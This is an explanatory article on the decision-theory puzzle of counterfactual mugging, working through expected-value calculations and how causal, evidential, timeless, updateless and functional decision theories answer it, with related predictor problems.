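# Counterfactual mugging and its high-stakes variant

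## The original problem

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. A being that predicts people's choices asks someone for money because they lost a coin toss. It says that if they had won, it would have paid them a much larger sum, provided it had predicted that they would pay after losing. Paying now gains the person nothing, but before the toss, anyone in their position would have wanted to be someone who pays. Philosophers and AI researchers use the case to distinguish two ideas of rational choice that usually lead to the same action: doing what is best given everything one knows now, and carrying out the plan that was best before one knew it. In a later, high-stakes variant, the being asks for only one dollar, and refusal can be accompanied by a million dollars of damage.

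Vladimir Nesov gave the standard statement of the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a short post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. It involves Omega, a stock character in puzzles of this kind, more descriptively called "the Predictor". Omega is honest and forecasts what an agent would choose, including in situations that never occur. It tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would hand over the $100 after tails.

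Nesov adds several conditions, most of which remove a reason for paying that would make the puzzle easy. The Predictor is completely honest and plays no tricks with words. Your choice affects nothing else in reality, so paying cannot earn you a reputation or a later favour. You hear of the game only after the coin has landed, so you could not have bound yourself in advance. You will never meet the Predictor again. You also cannot take comfort in what happens in other branches of the universe.

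On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Someone who accepts this could reason that a real copy of themselves is collecting $10,000 in another branch, and pay $100 for the copy's sake. In a postscript, Nesov therefore specifies that the coin is deterministic, that it lands tails in the overwhelming majority of branches, and that you don't care about the rest. He told a commenter that he was trying to make the case as inconvenient as possible.

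One reader complained that a coin which falls the same way nearly everywhere isn't fair, and that the question is therefore incoherent. I don't

 know which way it will land, and I have no reason to favour either side: an agent who can truthfully say that beforehand has all the fairness the calculation needs. Another reply in the thread goes further and lets the Predictor itself know how the coin will fall, so long as that knowledge played no part in its decision to offer the deal. The proviso matters. A Predictor that proposed the game only when it foresaw tails would never pay anybody, and the $10,000 would drop out of the reckoning.

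Several commenters tried to resolve the problem another way, by suggesting that the Predictor might make its forecast by running a copy of you, and that you might be the copy. In that case, your paying would cause the original you to receive $10,000. But the problem doesn't require a copy. One reply points out that the Predictor might learn your decision just by checking which decision theory you follow.

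### Two calculations

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. To compute it for Nesov's game, one must decide which probabilities to use and what the options are.

Take the moment before the toss. The probabilities are one half for each side. These are the prior, the probabilities an agent holds before the observation in question, here the news that the coin came up tails. The options at this stage are policies. A policy is a full rule that lays down what the agent does after each thing it might observe, as opposed to a single act. Since the Predictor requests money only after tails, just two policies matter: pay on request, or refuse. Nesov works out the first as

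0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

The policy of refusing is worth $0, because no money changes hands on either side of the coin.

After the Predictor speaks, the agent learns that the coin came up tails and updates, replacing its prior with probabilities conditional on what it has observed. The probability of heads drops from one half to zero. The agent then chooses between handing over the money, worth −$100, and keeping it, worth $0.

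| | Heads (reward side) | Tails (asking side) | Value by the prior | Value after updating on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on request | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both calculations are correct. The two methods agree in everyday decisions, so people rarely notice the difference between them. Someone who plans in the morning to take an umbrella if the forecast is for rain will still find that taking it is the best act when they hear that forecast. What they would have done on a dry forecast does not affect how wet they get in the rain, so they can ignore the dry case once they have ruled it out. In Nesov's game, the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails, so the policy that is best under the prior can include an act that is a plain loss when the agent does it.

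Paying is also the better policy under much weaker assumptions than those behind the $4,950 figure. If the prior probability of heads is q, paying is better whenever $10,000 × q exceeds $100 × (1 − q), which is true when q is above 1/101, or roughly 1%. The Predictor doesn't have to be perfect either. If the coin is fair and the Predictor forecasts payers and refusers alike with accuracy r, the policy of paying is worth $5,000 × r − $50. Refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − r), because the Predictor sometimes mistakes refusers for payers. Paying is therefore better when r exceeds 50.5%. But an agent who has already seen tails still loses $100 by paying, however accurate the Predictor is.

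### Committing beforehand, and being too late

Almost everyone accepts the first calculation as a guide to what one should do before the toss. Nesov describes how an agent can act on it by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refuses the Predictor its $100. After tails, refusing would then cost $1,000 and paying would cost $100, so even an agent that looks only at what is still possible will pay. The Predictor foresees this, and the agent gets $10,000 if the coin lands heads. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on counterfactual mugging, people agree that an agent who can commit in advance should do so, and the only dispute is about what an agent who did not commit should do.

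Nesov puts his agent in that position. Only "your ritual of cognition" stands between the Predictor and the money, he writes, and he ends by asking whether giving up $100 for a merely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning. The word had special significance on LessWrong, where a popular slogan was that rationalists should win. One can read the slogan as advice to keep the money, since the agent already knows it will not receive the $10,000.

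Some of the first readers tried to avoid the problem by committing to pay while they were reading about it. One of them argued that if p is the probability that you will one day face this game, resolving now to pay is worth $4,950 × p, which is tiny but positive. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who had never thought about the matter until the Predictor turned up. For that person, another commenter replied, adopting the resolution costs $100 immediately and earns money only through future games. It is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of another game is above about 2%, and Nesov set that chance at zero.

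A commenter who worked on AI took a harder line, arguing that an agent that refuses in such situations would rewrite itself to pay if it could, and that a theory of choice its own followers would abandon is not worth much study. Another reader, however, remarked that before the toss he would wish he had bound himself to pay, and that after tails he would wish he had bound himself to keep the money. He asked which body of information he was supposed to judge from. Much of the later literature amounts to attempts to answer that question.

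### One meeting only, and an earlier version

Nesov added the condition that the Predictor never returns to the postscript after a commenter said that his answer depended entirely on whether there would be more rounds. The problem is much easier with more rounds. Over a hundred independent games with about fifty heads and fifty tails, a consistent payer ends up roughly $495,000 richer, so paying $100 each time the coin lands tails looks worthwhile. According to the wiki entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist and the founder of LessWrong, has argued that most people say yes to paying if they imagine the Predictor as a regular part of the environment that often asks such questions. This may explain some of the intuitive appeal of paying even in the one-off case, since people can rarely be sure that they won't deal with someone again.

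Repetition is also the main difference between Nesov's problem and an earlier one. A comment under Nesov's post says that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a similar case in 2007, two years earlier, and credits it to Joshua Von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Easwaran's account confirms this. Each day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road. The traveller can choose whether to give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if, and only if, the traveller would have given a penny to a beggar that day. Von Korff's general rule was to plan all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility as judged now, and then to stick to the plan, which means giving the penny. The structure is the same as Nesov's, with the beggar as the asking side and the god as the reward side. But the traveller faces the choice repeatedly,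 while Nesov's agent faces it only once. Von Korff himself noted that if people could get food in no other way, the generous would visibly do well and generosity would spread.

### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

Counterfactual mugging is one of several puzzles about predictors, the best known of which is Newcomb's problem. A predictor sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would take both. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Yet agents who take only the opaque box get $1 million. An early commitment would resolve this problem too. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky observes that if an agent commits to taking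 only the opaque box before the predictor examines the agent, the commitment directly causes that box to be full.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is closer to Nesov's case in that the agent must hand over money at the end. A traveller without cash is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading faces will take the traveller to town only if the driver foresees that the traveller will pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing more by paying, but a traveller who would refuse to pay never gets the ride.

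In both Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent who follows the seemingly wasteful policy benefits from it. The one-boxer gets the million and the hitchhiker survives. Nesov wanted a case in which that agent does not benefit. In other problems, he wrote in the comments, you can pretend that your decision determines the past and pick the best outcome, whereas here you pick the worst one. Abram Demski names this contrast in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. Updateless reasoning means choosing the policy that is best by the prior and following it whatever one has since observed. Demski calls it "all-upside" when it leaves the agent better off in the situation where it is deciding, as in a variant of Newcomb's problem where the agent can work out the predictor's forecast before choosing. In "mixed-upside" cases such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves,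 which the deciding agent no longer believes exist. The wiki entry counts neither of the two older puzzles as mixed-upside.

The first commenter under Demski's post disputes his distinction, arguing that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case. For the commenter, the real difference is whether the agent could be in its present situation if it chose otherwise. A reply grants the point and restates the contrast in terms of commitments. Committing in an all-upside case rules out some possible situations, which is certainly an improvement, while committing in a mixed-upside case is a gamble whose merit depends on the prior. The amended version fits the examples well. If the driver never misreads a face, no one who would refuse to pay is ever in town deciding whether to. Nesov's Predictor, however, asks refusers for money exactly as often as payers, whenever the coin lands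 tails, and the refusers keep their $100.

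## What each decision theory recommends

A decision theory gives a rule for calculating an option's expected value. The main theories disagree about which probabilities to use and about what else an agent should imagine changing when it imagines choosing differently. In Nesov's game, they disagree about which probability of heads to use and whether the agent should imagine the Predictor's forecast changing with its choice.

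### Causal and evidential decision theory

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantity to maximise as

𝔼[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs].

Here 𝔼 is expected value, U is utility (in this case dollars), D is the agent's decision, Obs is what the agent has observed, and the vertical bar means "given". The *do* marks an intervention, in which the agent imagines setting its act to d from outside and works out the effects, holding fixed everything the act does not cause.

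A CDT agent that has heard the coin landed tails assigns heads a probability of zero. It also treats the forecast as fixed, because the forecast lies in the past. The only effect of paying is to lose $100, so the agent refuses.

Either updating on tails or holding the forecast fixed would be enough to produce this refusal. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* separates the two by considering when a CDT agent would commit to paying if the Predictor forecasts by scanning the agent. Before the scan, the agent commits, because doing so causes a favourable forecast. After the scan but before it learns how the coin fell, the agent declines. If p is the probability that the scan showed a payer, committing to pay is worth $5,000 × p − $50 and committing to refuse is worth $5,000 × p. The agent declines without having updated on tails, because its commitment comes too late to influence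 the forecast and paying adds only an even chance of losing $100.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) drops the *do*. The agent chooses the act that, taken as evidence, goes with the highest expected value:

𝔼[U | D = d, Obs = obs].

EDT agents take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem because doing so is good evidence that the box is full, even though it doesn't cause the box to be full. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor that is right 99% of the time. An agent that supposes it takes only the opaque box should be 99% sure that box is full, so this option has an expected value of $990,000. If it supposes it takes both boxes, it should be 99% sure the opaque box is empty, so that option has an expected value of $11,000.

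An EDT agent can refuse to pay in Nesov's game while accepting that paying is excellent evidence that the Predictor forecast a payer. The Predictor's reward depends on the forecast only after heads, so after tails the expected value of paying is −$100 and that of refusing is $0, whatever the Predictor forecast. Newcomb's problem is different because the agent's act is evidence about a million dollars that may be in front of it, whereas an agent who sees tails in Nesov's game already knows it hasn't won the prize.

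If someone asks the EDT agent to commit before revealing the coin, it agrees to pay, even when the scan is already over. It only has to regard its choice as correlated with the forecast, not as a cause of it. (According to the wiki entry, this correlation is a customary assumption of the set-up, which EDT itself doesn't guarantee.) Once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, it refuses to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar reversal in a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the second box only if it foresees that the agent will take that box alone on seeing it full. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. If it knew in advance that it would do this, it would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what the boxes contain.

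According to the wiki entry, CDT and EDT agents can both end up paying if they hold the unusual belief that they might be the Predictor's simulation. Suppose the Predictor runs a simulation only after heads, and the agent cares about the original's bank balance. If the agent gives probability s to being the simulation, paying is better when $10,000 × s exceeds $100 × (1 − s), so a suspicion of about 1% is enough. An EDT agent can also pay because it is already certain that it will. The expected value of refusing is then undefined, since one can't condition on an event of probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this dependence on the agent's expectations about itself as a defect of EDT, and it hardly seems like a reason to pay.

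### The problem timeless decision theory left open

Yudkowsky thought refusing was wrong, and in 2009 he was working on a theory intended to do better than CDT and EDT. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) presents the theory as an extension of the causal diagrams used in CDT. The diagram represents the agent as a computation and records which other things run the same computation or a correlated one. When the agent imagines its computation giving a different result, it imagines those other things changing too. A sufficiently good forecast of the agent is one of them, so the agent does not treat the forecast as fixed, even though the Predictor made it earlier.

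That solves Newcomb's problem, but in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can’t Solve* (2009), Yudkowsky listed Nesov's game, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, among the problems for which he had no general theory. He first credited the game to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, then added a correction that Nesov had invented this version independently. He had no doubt that paying was right, because an agent expecting many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them.

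Yudkowsky lacked an algorithm that would produce this answer. When the Predictor asks for the money, the agent already knows how the coin landed, and the timeless theory, as he had it then, included no rule for setting that knowledge aside. In this theory the forecast varies with the choice, but it affects the payoff only if the coin landed the other way, and the agent assigns that case probability zero. The expected payoffs are therefore the same as under EDT. Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to decide "as if" he didn't know the result of the toss, but had no good formal way to make a decision in one state of knowledge depend on the decision he would have made in another.

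Parfit's hitchhiker seems to raise the same difficulty, because a hitchhiker who has reached town also knows that the ride is over. Yudkowsky still considered that problem solved, probably because the ride depends on what the hitchhiker computes, whereas Nesov's coin lands the same way whatever the agent computes.

Readers continued to disagree about whether a timeless agent would pay. In the thread *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010), one reply says that the theory is underspecified, and that Nesov believed it could be set up by hand to pay while others were sceptical. Another points out that a paying agent expects $4,950 before the toss, and finds it odd that a "timeless" agent should lose this merely because time has passed. That is a fair complaint about the name, but it doesn't show that the theory recommends paying, and refusal is the more natural reading of what Yudkowsky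 had described.

### Updateless decision theory as an algorithm

Wei Dai (2009) supplied the missing algorithm within months. *Towards a New Decision Theory* models the agent as a program, S, which receives an input X, all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that calls S at various points. Choosing Y determines what the world program gets back wherever it calls S with input X, and also wherever it runs something logically tied to S, such as an accurate forecast.

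Dai wrote Nesov's game as a few lines of code, giving the agent an opening balance of $100. (Dai's version asks for payment after heads, but this report follows Nesov and uses tails.) If the coin lands tails, the world program calls S and subtracts $100 if S outputs "pay". If it lands heads, the program runs the Predictor's forecast of what S would return after tails, and adds $10,000 if the forecast is "pay". An agent that pays therefore finishes with $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. One that refuses finishes with $100 either way. Receiving "tails" as input only determines which output S has to supply, and the world program still includes the heads branch.

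Dai's proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a precise statement of it, including a revised version called UDT 1.1. The agent first considers every policy f it might be following. For each one, it calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all possible histories E of the world. U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the prior probability that it comes about if the agent follows f. The agent finds the policy f\* with the highest total. Only then does it use its observation X, by looking up what f\* prescribes for X and doing that.

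With a perfect Predictor, Nesov's game has four histories to consider:

| History E | U(E) | M(pay, E) | M(refuse, E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, with the reward | +$10,000 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Heads, without the reward | $0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tails, agent pays | −$100 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tails, agent refuses | $0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The two sums are

EU(pay) = 1/2 × $10,000 + 0 × $0 + 1/2 × (−$100) + 0 × $0 = $4,950,

EU(refuse) = 0 × $10,000 + 1/2 × $0 + 0 × (−$100) + 1/2 × $0 = $0.

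So f\* is the policy of paying. When the agent observes tails and a request for money, it looks up the entry for that observation and hands over $100. It knows that the coin landed tails but doesn't use that fact to decide which policy is best.

If the Predictor is imperfect, only the M columns change. The 1/2 probability of heads is then divided between the first two rows, for both a payer and a refuser.

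UDT's recommendation therefore depends heavily on M, but the formula doesn't specify where M comes from. Dai called it the agent's "mathematical intuition" and left its workings as an open problem. If an agent's M gave the reward the same probability under both policies, because the agent took the forecast to be unrelated to what it does, UDT would recommend refusing. UDT recommends paying only if the agent assumes that the forecast depends on its policy. That assumption holds in this game because the Predictor is reliable by stipulation, but in a less artificial case the agent would have to work out for itself whether the forecast depends on its policy.

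Despite its name, an updateless agent still responds to evidence, as an example from Dai shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. As each ball comes out, the agent has to state the probability that it is red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. A UDT agent chooses the policy with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. That policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those remaining, so after a red first ball the agent says 4/9. An agent that updates would say the same, so the best policy and the best act after updating coincide, as they do with the umbrella.

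### Single outputs and whole policies

In Dai's original version, now known as UDT 1.0, the agent takes the input it has received and chooses the single output with the highest expected utility by the prior, without comparing whole policies. In McAllister's notation, M then takes three arguments, which are the input, the output and the history. This makes no difference in Nesov's game, because the Predictor asks for money on only one side of the coin. Choosing the output for tails therefore amounts to choosing the whole policy, and the expected value of paying is again $4,950.

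The wiki entry describes a game in which different versions of UDT can make different choices. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and if the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing. The agent should take $20 on both sides. But a UDT 1.0 agent chooses its output only for the side it sees, and has beliefs about its output for the other side. Let q be the probability it gives to choosing $10 there. Then choosing $10 here has an expected value of $10 × q, choosing $20 has an expected value of $20 × (1 − q), and $10 is the better choice whenever q is greater than 2/3. If the agent reasons the same way on both sides, it can end up taking $10 on both, as it expected.

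A UDT 1.1 agent compares four policies. Taking $20 on both sides is worth $20, taking $10 on both sides is worth $10, and either mixed policy is worth nothing. It therefore takes $20 on both sides, whatever it previously believed about itself. The revision matters in games where the agent may have to decide after more than one possible observation, because its choice after one must coordinate with what it would have done after a different one.

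### Two questions that sort the theories

Yudkowsky and Soares later proposed functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares give the analogy of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. It makes no sense to imagine one displaying a different answer while the other still displays 7336. Similarly, when an FDT agent imagines its function giving a different output, it also imagines a different forecast.

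FDT differs from timeless decision theory in how it treats observations. A CDT agent conditions on what it sees, while an FDT agent uses what it sees to identify which output it is choosing. After seeing tails, the FDT agent intervenes on "the output of my function when the input is tails" and leaves the coin's prior probabilities unchanged. In Nesov's game, this gives the same calculation as UDT, so the agent pays.

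An FDT agent also takes just one box when it can see that both are full. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when the agent imagines taking both, it imagines a world in which it would probably have seen an empty box. That explanation doesn't apply to Nesov's game, where the agent must give half its weight to heads even after seeing tails.

MacDermott and colleagues classify these theories using causal diagrams in which each ordinary variable has another variable above it, representing the rule that governs it. The variable above the agent's act is its decision rule, and a competent predictor's forecast depends on that rule. In the theories they call updateful, the agent chooses an act and conditions on its observation, while in those they call updateless, it chooses a decision rule and doesn't condition on its observation. The theories also differ in which links between the choice and the rest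 of the world they count. Some count anything the choice is evidence for, some count only its physical effects, and some count both its physical effects and whatever follows from it logically.

The two questions yield six theories. MacDermott and colleagues compare them on Newcomb's problem, its transparent version and a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Their formulas give these verdicts on Nesov's game:

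| | Evidence counts | Physical causation counts | Logical dependence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chooses an act, given tails** | EDT: refuse | CDT: refuse | Updateful FDT: refuse |
| **Chooses a rule, by the prior** | Updateless EDT: pay | Updateless CDT: pay | FDT: pay |

Every theory in the top row refuses and every theory in the bottom row pays. Once the agent has conditioned on tails, no link between its choice and the forecast can earn it anything, so it doesn't matter which links it recognises. If the agent instead uses its prior to choose a decision rule, the forecast depends on that rule in all three senses. The rule even physically causes the forecast, because the Predictor could examine the rule before making it.

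MacDermott and colleagues insist that an agent has to both choose a rule instead of an act and stop conditioning on what it observes. The CDT agent that declines to commit between the scan and the reveal shows why the second change isn't enough on its own. It doesn't yet know the coin's result, but it is choosing an act that comes too late to affect the forecast. Choosing a rule while conditioning on tails doesn't help either, because the agent has already ruled out heads.

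Updateless CDT and FDT give different recommendations in another problem, a prisoner's dilemma between two programs with identical source code. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. An updateless CDT agent defects because physically altering its own compiled program would leave its twin's program unchanged. An FDT agent cooperates because it treats its twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own.

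Yudkowsky's timeless theory, as he described it in 2009, comes closest to updateful FDT, but the fit is imperfect because he claimed to have solved Parfit's hitchhiker. UDT belongs in the bottom row, but its column is disputed. According to the wiki entry, Dai used a formulation like EDT's. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that Dai intended the theory to be evidential, but still prefer to class it with FDT. The dispute doesn't affect what UDT recommends in Nesov's game.

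FDT has a gap similar to the one UDT has in M. An agent can use FDT only if it already has a diagram of what depends logically on its decision, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to get such a diagram from observation is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT may be an adequate substitute for FDT because it needs only correlations, which an agent can estimate by watching others.

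### A prior with other predictors in it

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by the LessWrong contributor AlephNeil, lists submitting to a counterfactual mugging among the results of UDT, without conditions. But the figure of $4,950 comes from a prior in which the game is certain to take place and only the coin flip is uncertain. An agent that chose its policy before learning anything would also have to consider worlds with no Predictor and worlds with a different Predictor.

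A discussion under Nesov's original post, *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, had already brought in a rival called No-mega. In 2020 a LessWrong post developed the idea with numbers, under the spelling Nomega. This being pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the Predictor and nothing to anyone who would pay. Let the prior give probability 1/4 to the Predictor with heads, 1/4 to the Predictor with tails and 1/2 to Nomega. Then

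EU(pay) = 1/4 × $10,000 + 1/4 × (−$100) + 1/2 × $0 = $2,475,

EU(refuse) = 1/4 × $0 + 1/4 × $0 + 1/2 × $10,000 = $5,000.

The agent refuses. When the Predictor appears, the agent learns that it isn't in Nomega's world, but it has also learned that the coin didn't land heads. If it isn't allowed to use one of these facts to revise its policy, it apparently isn't allowed to use the other.

The arithmetic is correct, and it refutes the claim that UDT recommends paying regardless of the prior. More generally, if g is the prior probability of Nesov's game and n is the prior probability of Nomega, paying is better only when n is less than 0.495 × g. CDT and EDT agents don't need to compare these priors, because they stop considering Nomega once they know they are dealing with someone else.

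It is much less convincing as a reason to think that an actual UDT agent would refuse. One reply to the post objects that adding a suitable being to the prior could make a UDT agent do anything in any thought experiment. A commenter in the earlier discussion makes the same point with a MetaOmega, who pays only people whom No-mega wouldn't have paid, but concedes having no formal test for which additions are illegitimate. Another reply to the 2020 post argues that Nomega should have a much lower prior probability than the Predictor. Describing Nomega requires describing the Predictor's game as well, and many priors favour worlds with shorter descriptions. If a prior halves a world's probability for each additional bit of description, two additional bits are enough to bring n below the threshold, so a single Nomega wouldn't stop a UDT agent from paying.

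A harder question is which facts the agent should ignore. The thread *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* presents a dilemma. If the agent updates on the Predictor's existence, why shouldn't it also update on the coin? If it updates on neither, it should follow the best policy by its original prior, which nobody has calculated. A reply defends the usual practice by arguing that thought experiments are meant to test particular features of a theory and should be redesigned if outside possibilities interfere. This is a good reason to keep using Nesov's two-branch prior to isolate the effect of not updating on the coin, but it depends on the purpose of the thought experiment. The formula for EU(f) works with any prior, so it gives an agent who has really met the Predictor no reason to take the meeting for granted while treating the toss as undecided.

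## In what sense agents who pay do better

Supporters of paying often argue that agents who pay end up richer than agents who refuse. In Nesov's game, whether this is true depends on which agents one counts.

Suppose 200 people who would all pay each meet the Predictor once, and the Predictor tosses a separate coin for each of them. The coins land 100 heads and 100 tails. The people who see tails pay a total of $10,000 and the people who see heads collect a total of $1,000,000, leaving the group $990,000 richer. A group of 200 refusers would neither gain nor lose money.

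| Average result per person | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 players | +$4,950 | $0 |
| The 100 who saw heads | +$10,000 | $0 |
| The 100 who saw tails | −$100 | $0 |

Payers come out ahead as a group even if the split is uneven, unless the coin lands heads no more than once in 200 tosses. But nobody in the group receives $4,950. In the repeated game, each payer's wins make up for their losses, whereas here the people who saw tails never get anything back. Among them, payers end up $100 poorer than refusers.

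The 200 players are also an addition to the problem, since Nesov's Predictor makes its offer once. If many people do play, it matters a great deal whether they share a coin. One commenter under Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* posed as Omega and told all the readers that the coin had come up tails and each of them should now hand over $100. In that version, 200 payers lose $20,000 between them, 200 refusers lose nothing, and no payer gets rich. The policy of paying is still worth $4,950 per player under the prior, because the coin could have landed heads for everyone. But that figure is an average over an outcome that happened and one that didn't, not over people. Demski writes in *Two Types of Updatelessness* that the claim of higher expected value in such cases is "quite subjective" and depends entirely on one's prior. With separate coins, the prior probabilities roughly match the shares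 of players who get heads and tails, which is probably why imagining a population persuades people.

In the discussion thread, one of Nesov's readers considered a version in which Omega asks for 15 murders. The reader felt much less uncomfortable about complying after imagining "a world full of other people" with similar dilemmas, and concluded that some of the original reluctance had been social. Another explanation is that the imagined world includes many people who collect the reward.

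### Why each side prefers its own comparison

To a payer, judging the policy of paying only by the players who saw tails is like judging fire insurance only by the households that never had a fire. Players control only how they respond to the coin, so a fair test of a response has to include both heads and tails.

One commenter described the case where the coin lands heads. Omega apologises and says it would have given you $10,000, but you would have refused to pay the $100. You would surely wish you were a payer. Another reader swapped the amounts. If Omega tells you that you missed $100 because you would have refused to pay $10,000, you would also wish you were a payer, although on a fair coin that policy loses $4,950 on average. The first commenter replied that the relative frequencies matter. If Omega asks for the $10,000 one time in a billion and otherwise gives willing payers $100,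 being willing to pay costs a thousandth of a cent on average, far less than it gains. This seems right, but it also means that regret after heads is no argument for paying until one has weighed it against regret after tails, using the prior probability of each.

The thread also contains a more everyday case. A company sells 100 lottery tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. Only two are left, including the winner, and you are out when the seller calls. A neighbour buys one for you, it loses, and the neighbour would like the $100 back. Several readers thought you should pay, since the ticket was worth $5,000 at the time. Others pointed out that you will go on living next door to this person, and that the neighbour might have given you the winnings whether or not you were someone who reimburses people. Both objections are good, because the duty to repay a neighbour doesn't carry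 over to a stranger who will never return, and Nesov's game is a puzzle because the reward depends on willingness to pay.

Refusers want to compare people who face the same choice with the same information. This excludes the payers who collected $10,000, because they never had to decide whether to part with $100. The reader who asked which body of information to judge from thought the natural choice was the one he actually had after learning of tails, and added that it seems to be the one that "WINS (at least in this world)". His comparison shows the effect of the act, since of two people who have seen the same coin and heard the same request, the one who hands over $100 ends up $100 poorer. It doesn't show the full effect of the policy, because a policy also has effects when the coin lands heads, and he leaves that case out.

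Refusing to pay in Nesov's game is easier to defend than taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where everyone makes the choice and those who take one box leave much richer. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher and critic of functional decision theory, holds that taking both is rational in the version with transparent boxes because it guarantees an extra $1,000. He holds this even though almost everyone who takes just one leaves with a million. On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that taking one box is rational because they judge the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. To resist that conclusion, Schwarz has to separate being rational from ending up rich. A refuser in Nesov's game doesn't need that separation, because refusers are the richer ones among the people who actually decide whether to pay. Anyone who defends paying by its results has to count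 people who never made the decision.

Results also depend on who is giving out the money. In the discussion of *Functional Decision Theory Not Even Wrong Also Wrong*, a critic imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in functional decision theory. Believers would fare terribly, but the example is weak because the government punishes them for an opinion rather than a choice. It is easy to build a version that depends on choices, in which someone rewards people for refusing to pay.

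### How unreliable the Predictor can be

Let a be the probability that the Predictor forecasts payment when it examines a payer, and b the probability that it makes the same forecast about a refuser. Let q be the prior probability of heads. Being a payer instead of a refuser raises the chance of a reward after heads by a − b, and costs $100 after tails. Paying is therefore the better policy when

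q × (a − b) × $10,000 > (1 − q) × $100.

With a fair coin, this simplifies to a − b > 0.01, so payers do better if they are more than one percentage point more likely than refusers to get the favourable forecast.

If the Predictor is right about both kinds of agent with the same probability r, then a − b = 2r − 1. With a fair coin the condition is (2r − 1) × $10,000 > $100, which gives the earlier threshold of 50.5% for accuracy. With a perfect Predictor it gives the earlier threshold of 1/101 for heads. Each figure assumes that the other part of the set-up is ideal. A biased coin and an unreliable Predictor together are more demanding:

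| Prior probability of heads | Accuracy r above which paying is better |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 59.5% |
| 2% | 74.5% |
| 1/101 | not even a perfect Predictor is enough |

Whether paying does better depends mostly on how large the reward is relative to the payment. One of Nesov's commenters pointed out that in Newcomb's problem any accuracy above one half is enough if the prize is large enough, and that a ratio of 100 to 1 requires just over 50.5%. Nesov's game has the same ratio and the same threshold. If the reward were only $200, paying would do better with a fair coin only if the Predictor were right more than 75% of the time, and with a perfect Predictor only if the coin landed heads more than a third of the time.

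A refuser whom the Predictor mistakes for a payer would do better still, collecting $10,000 after heads and keeping its $100 after tails. The same commenter considered attempting this kind of deception in Newcomb's problem and thought that even modest accuracy would defeat it, since only agents who actually take both boxes can gain from a mistake. For deception to beat paying in Nesov's game, the deceiver has to bring b to within one percentage point of a. Someone who can do that should refuse, but the Predictor then has almost no ability to predict whether that person would pay.

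A good track record doesn't guarantee that paying is worthwhile. Suppose nine people in ten are payers and the Predictor always forecasts payment. It is right 90% of the time, but a and b are both 1, so refusers get the reward too and paying after tails only loses $100. The agent needs to know whether the forecast would have been different if the agent had been different, and a high overall accuracy isn't enough to determine that.

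### A being that pays refusers

The threshold calculations assume that nobody pays people for refusing. No-mega, the rival being introduced earlier, does exactly that. In the 2009 comment *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, it shares a magic box with Omega, and the box has a number p written on it. When you open the box, No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses a fair coin and plays Nesov's game. If you can commit yourself before opening it, the two policies are worth

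EU(pay) = (1 − p) × $4,950,

EU(refuse) = p × $10,000.

They are equal when p = 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331. Below that figure paying is better, and above it refusing is better. (A commenter who did this calculation got 9/29, or about 0.310, by entering the $100 as a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.)

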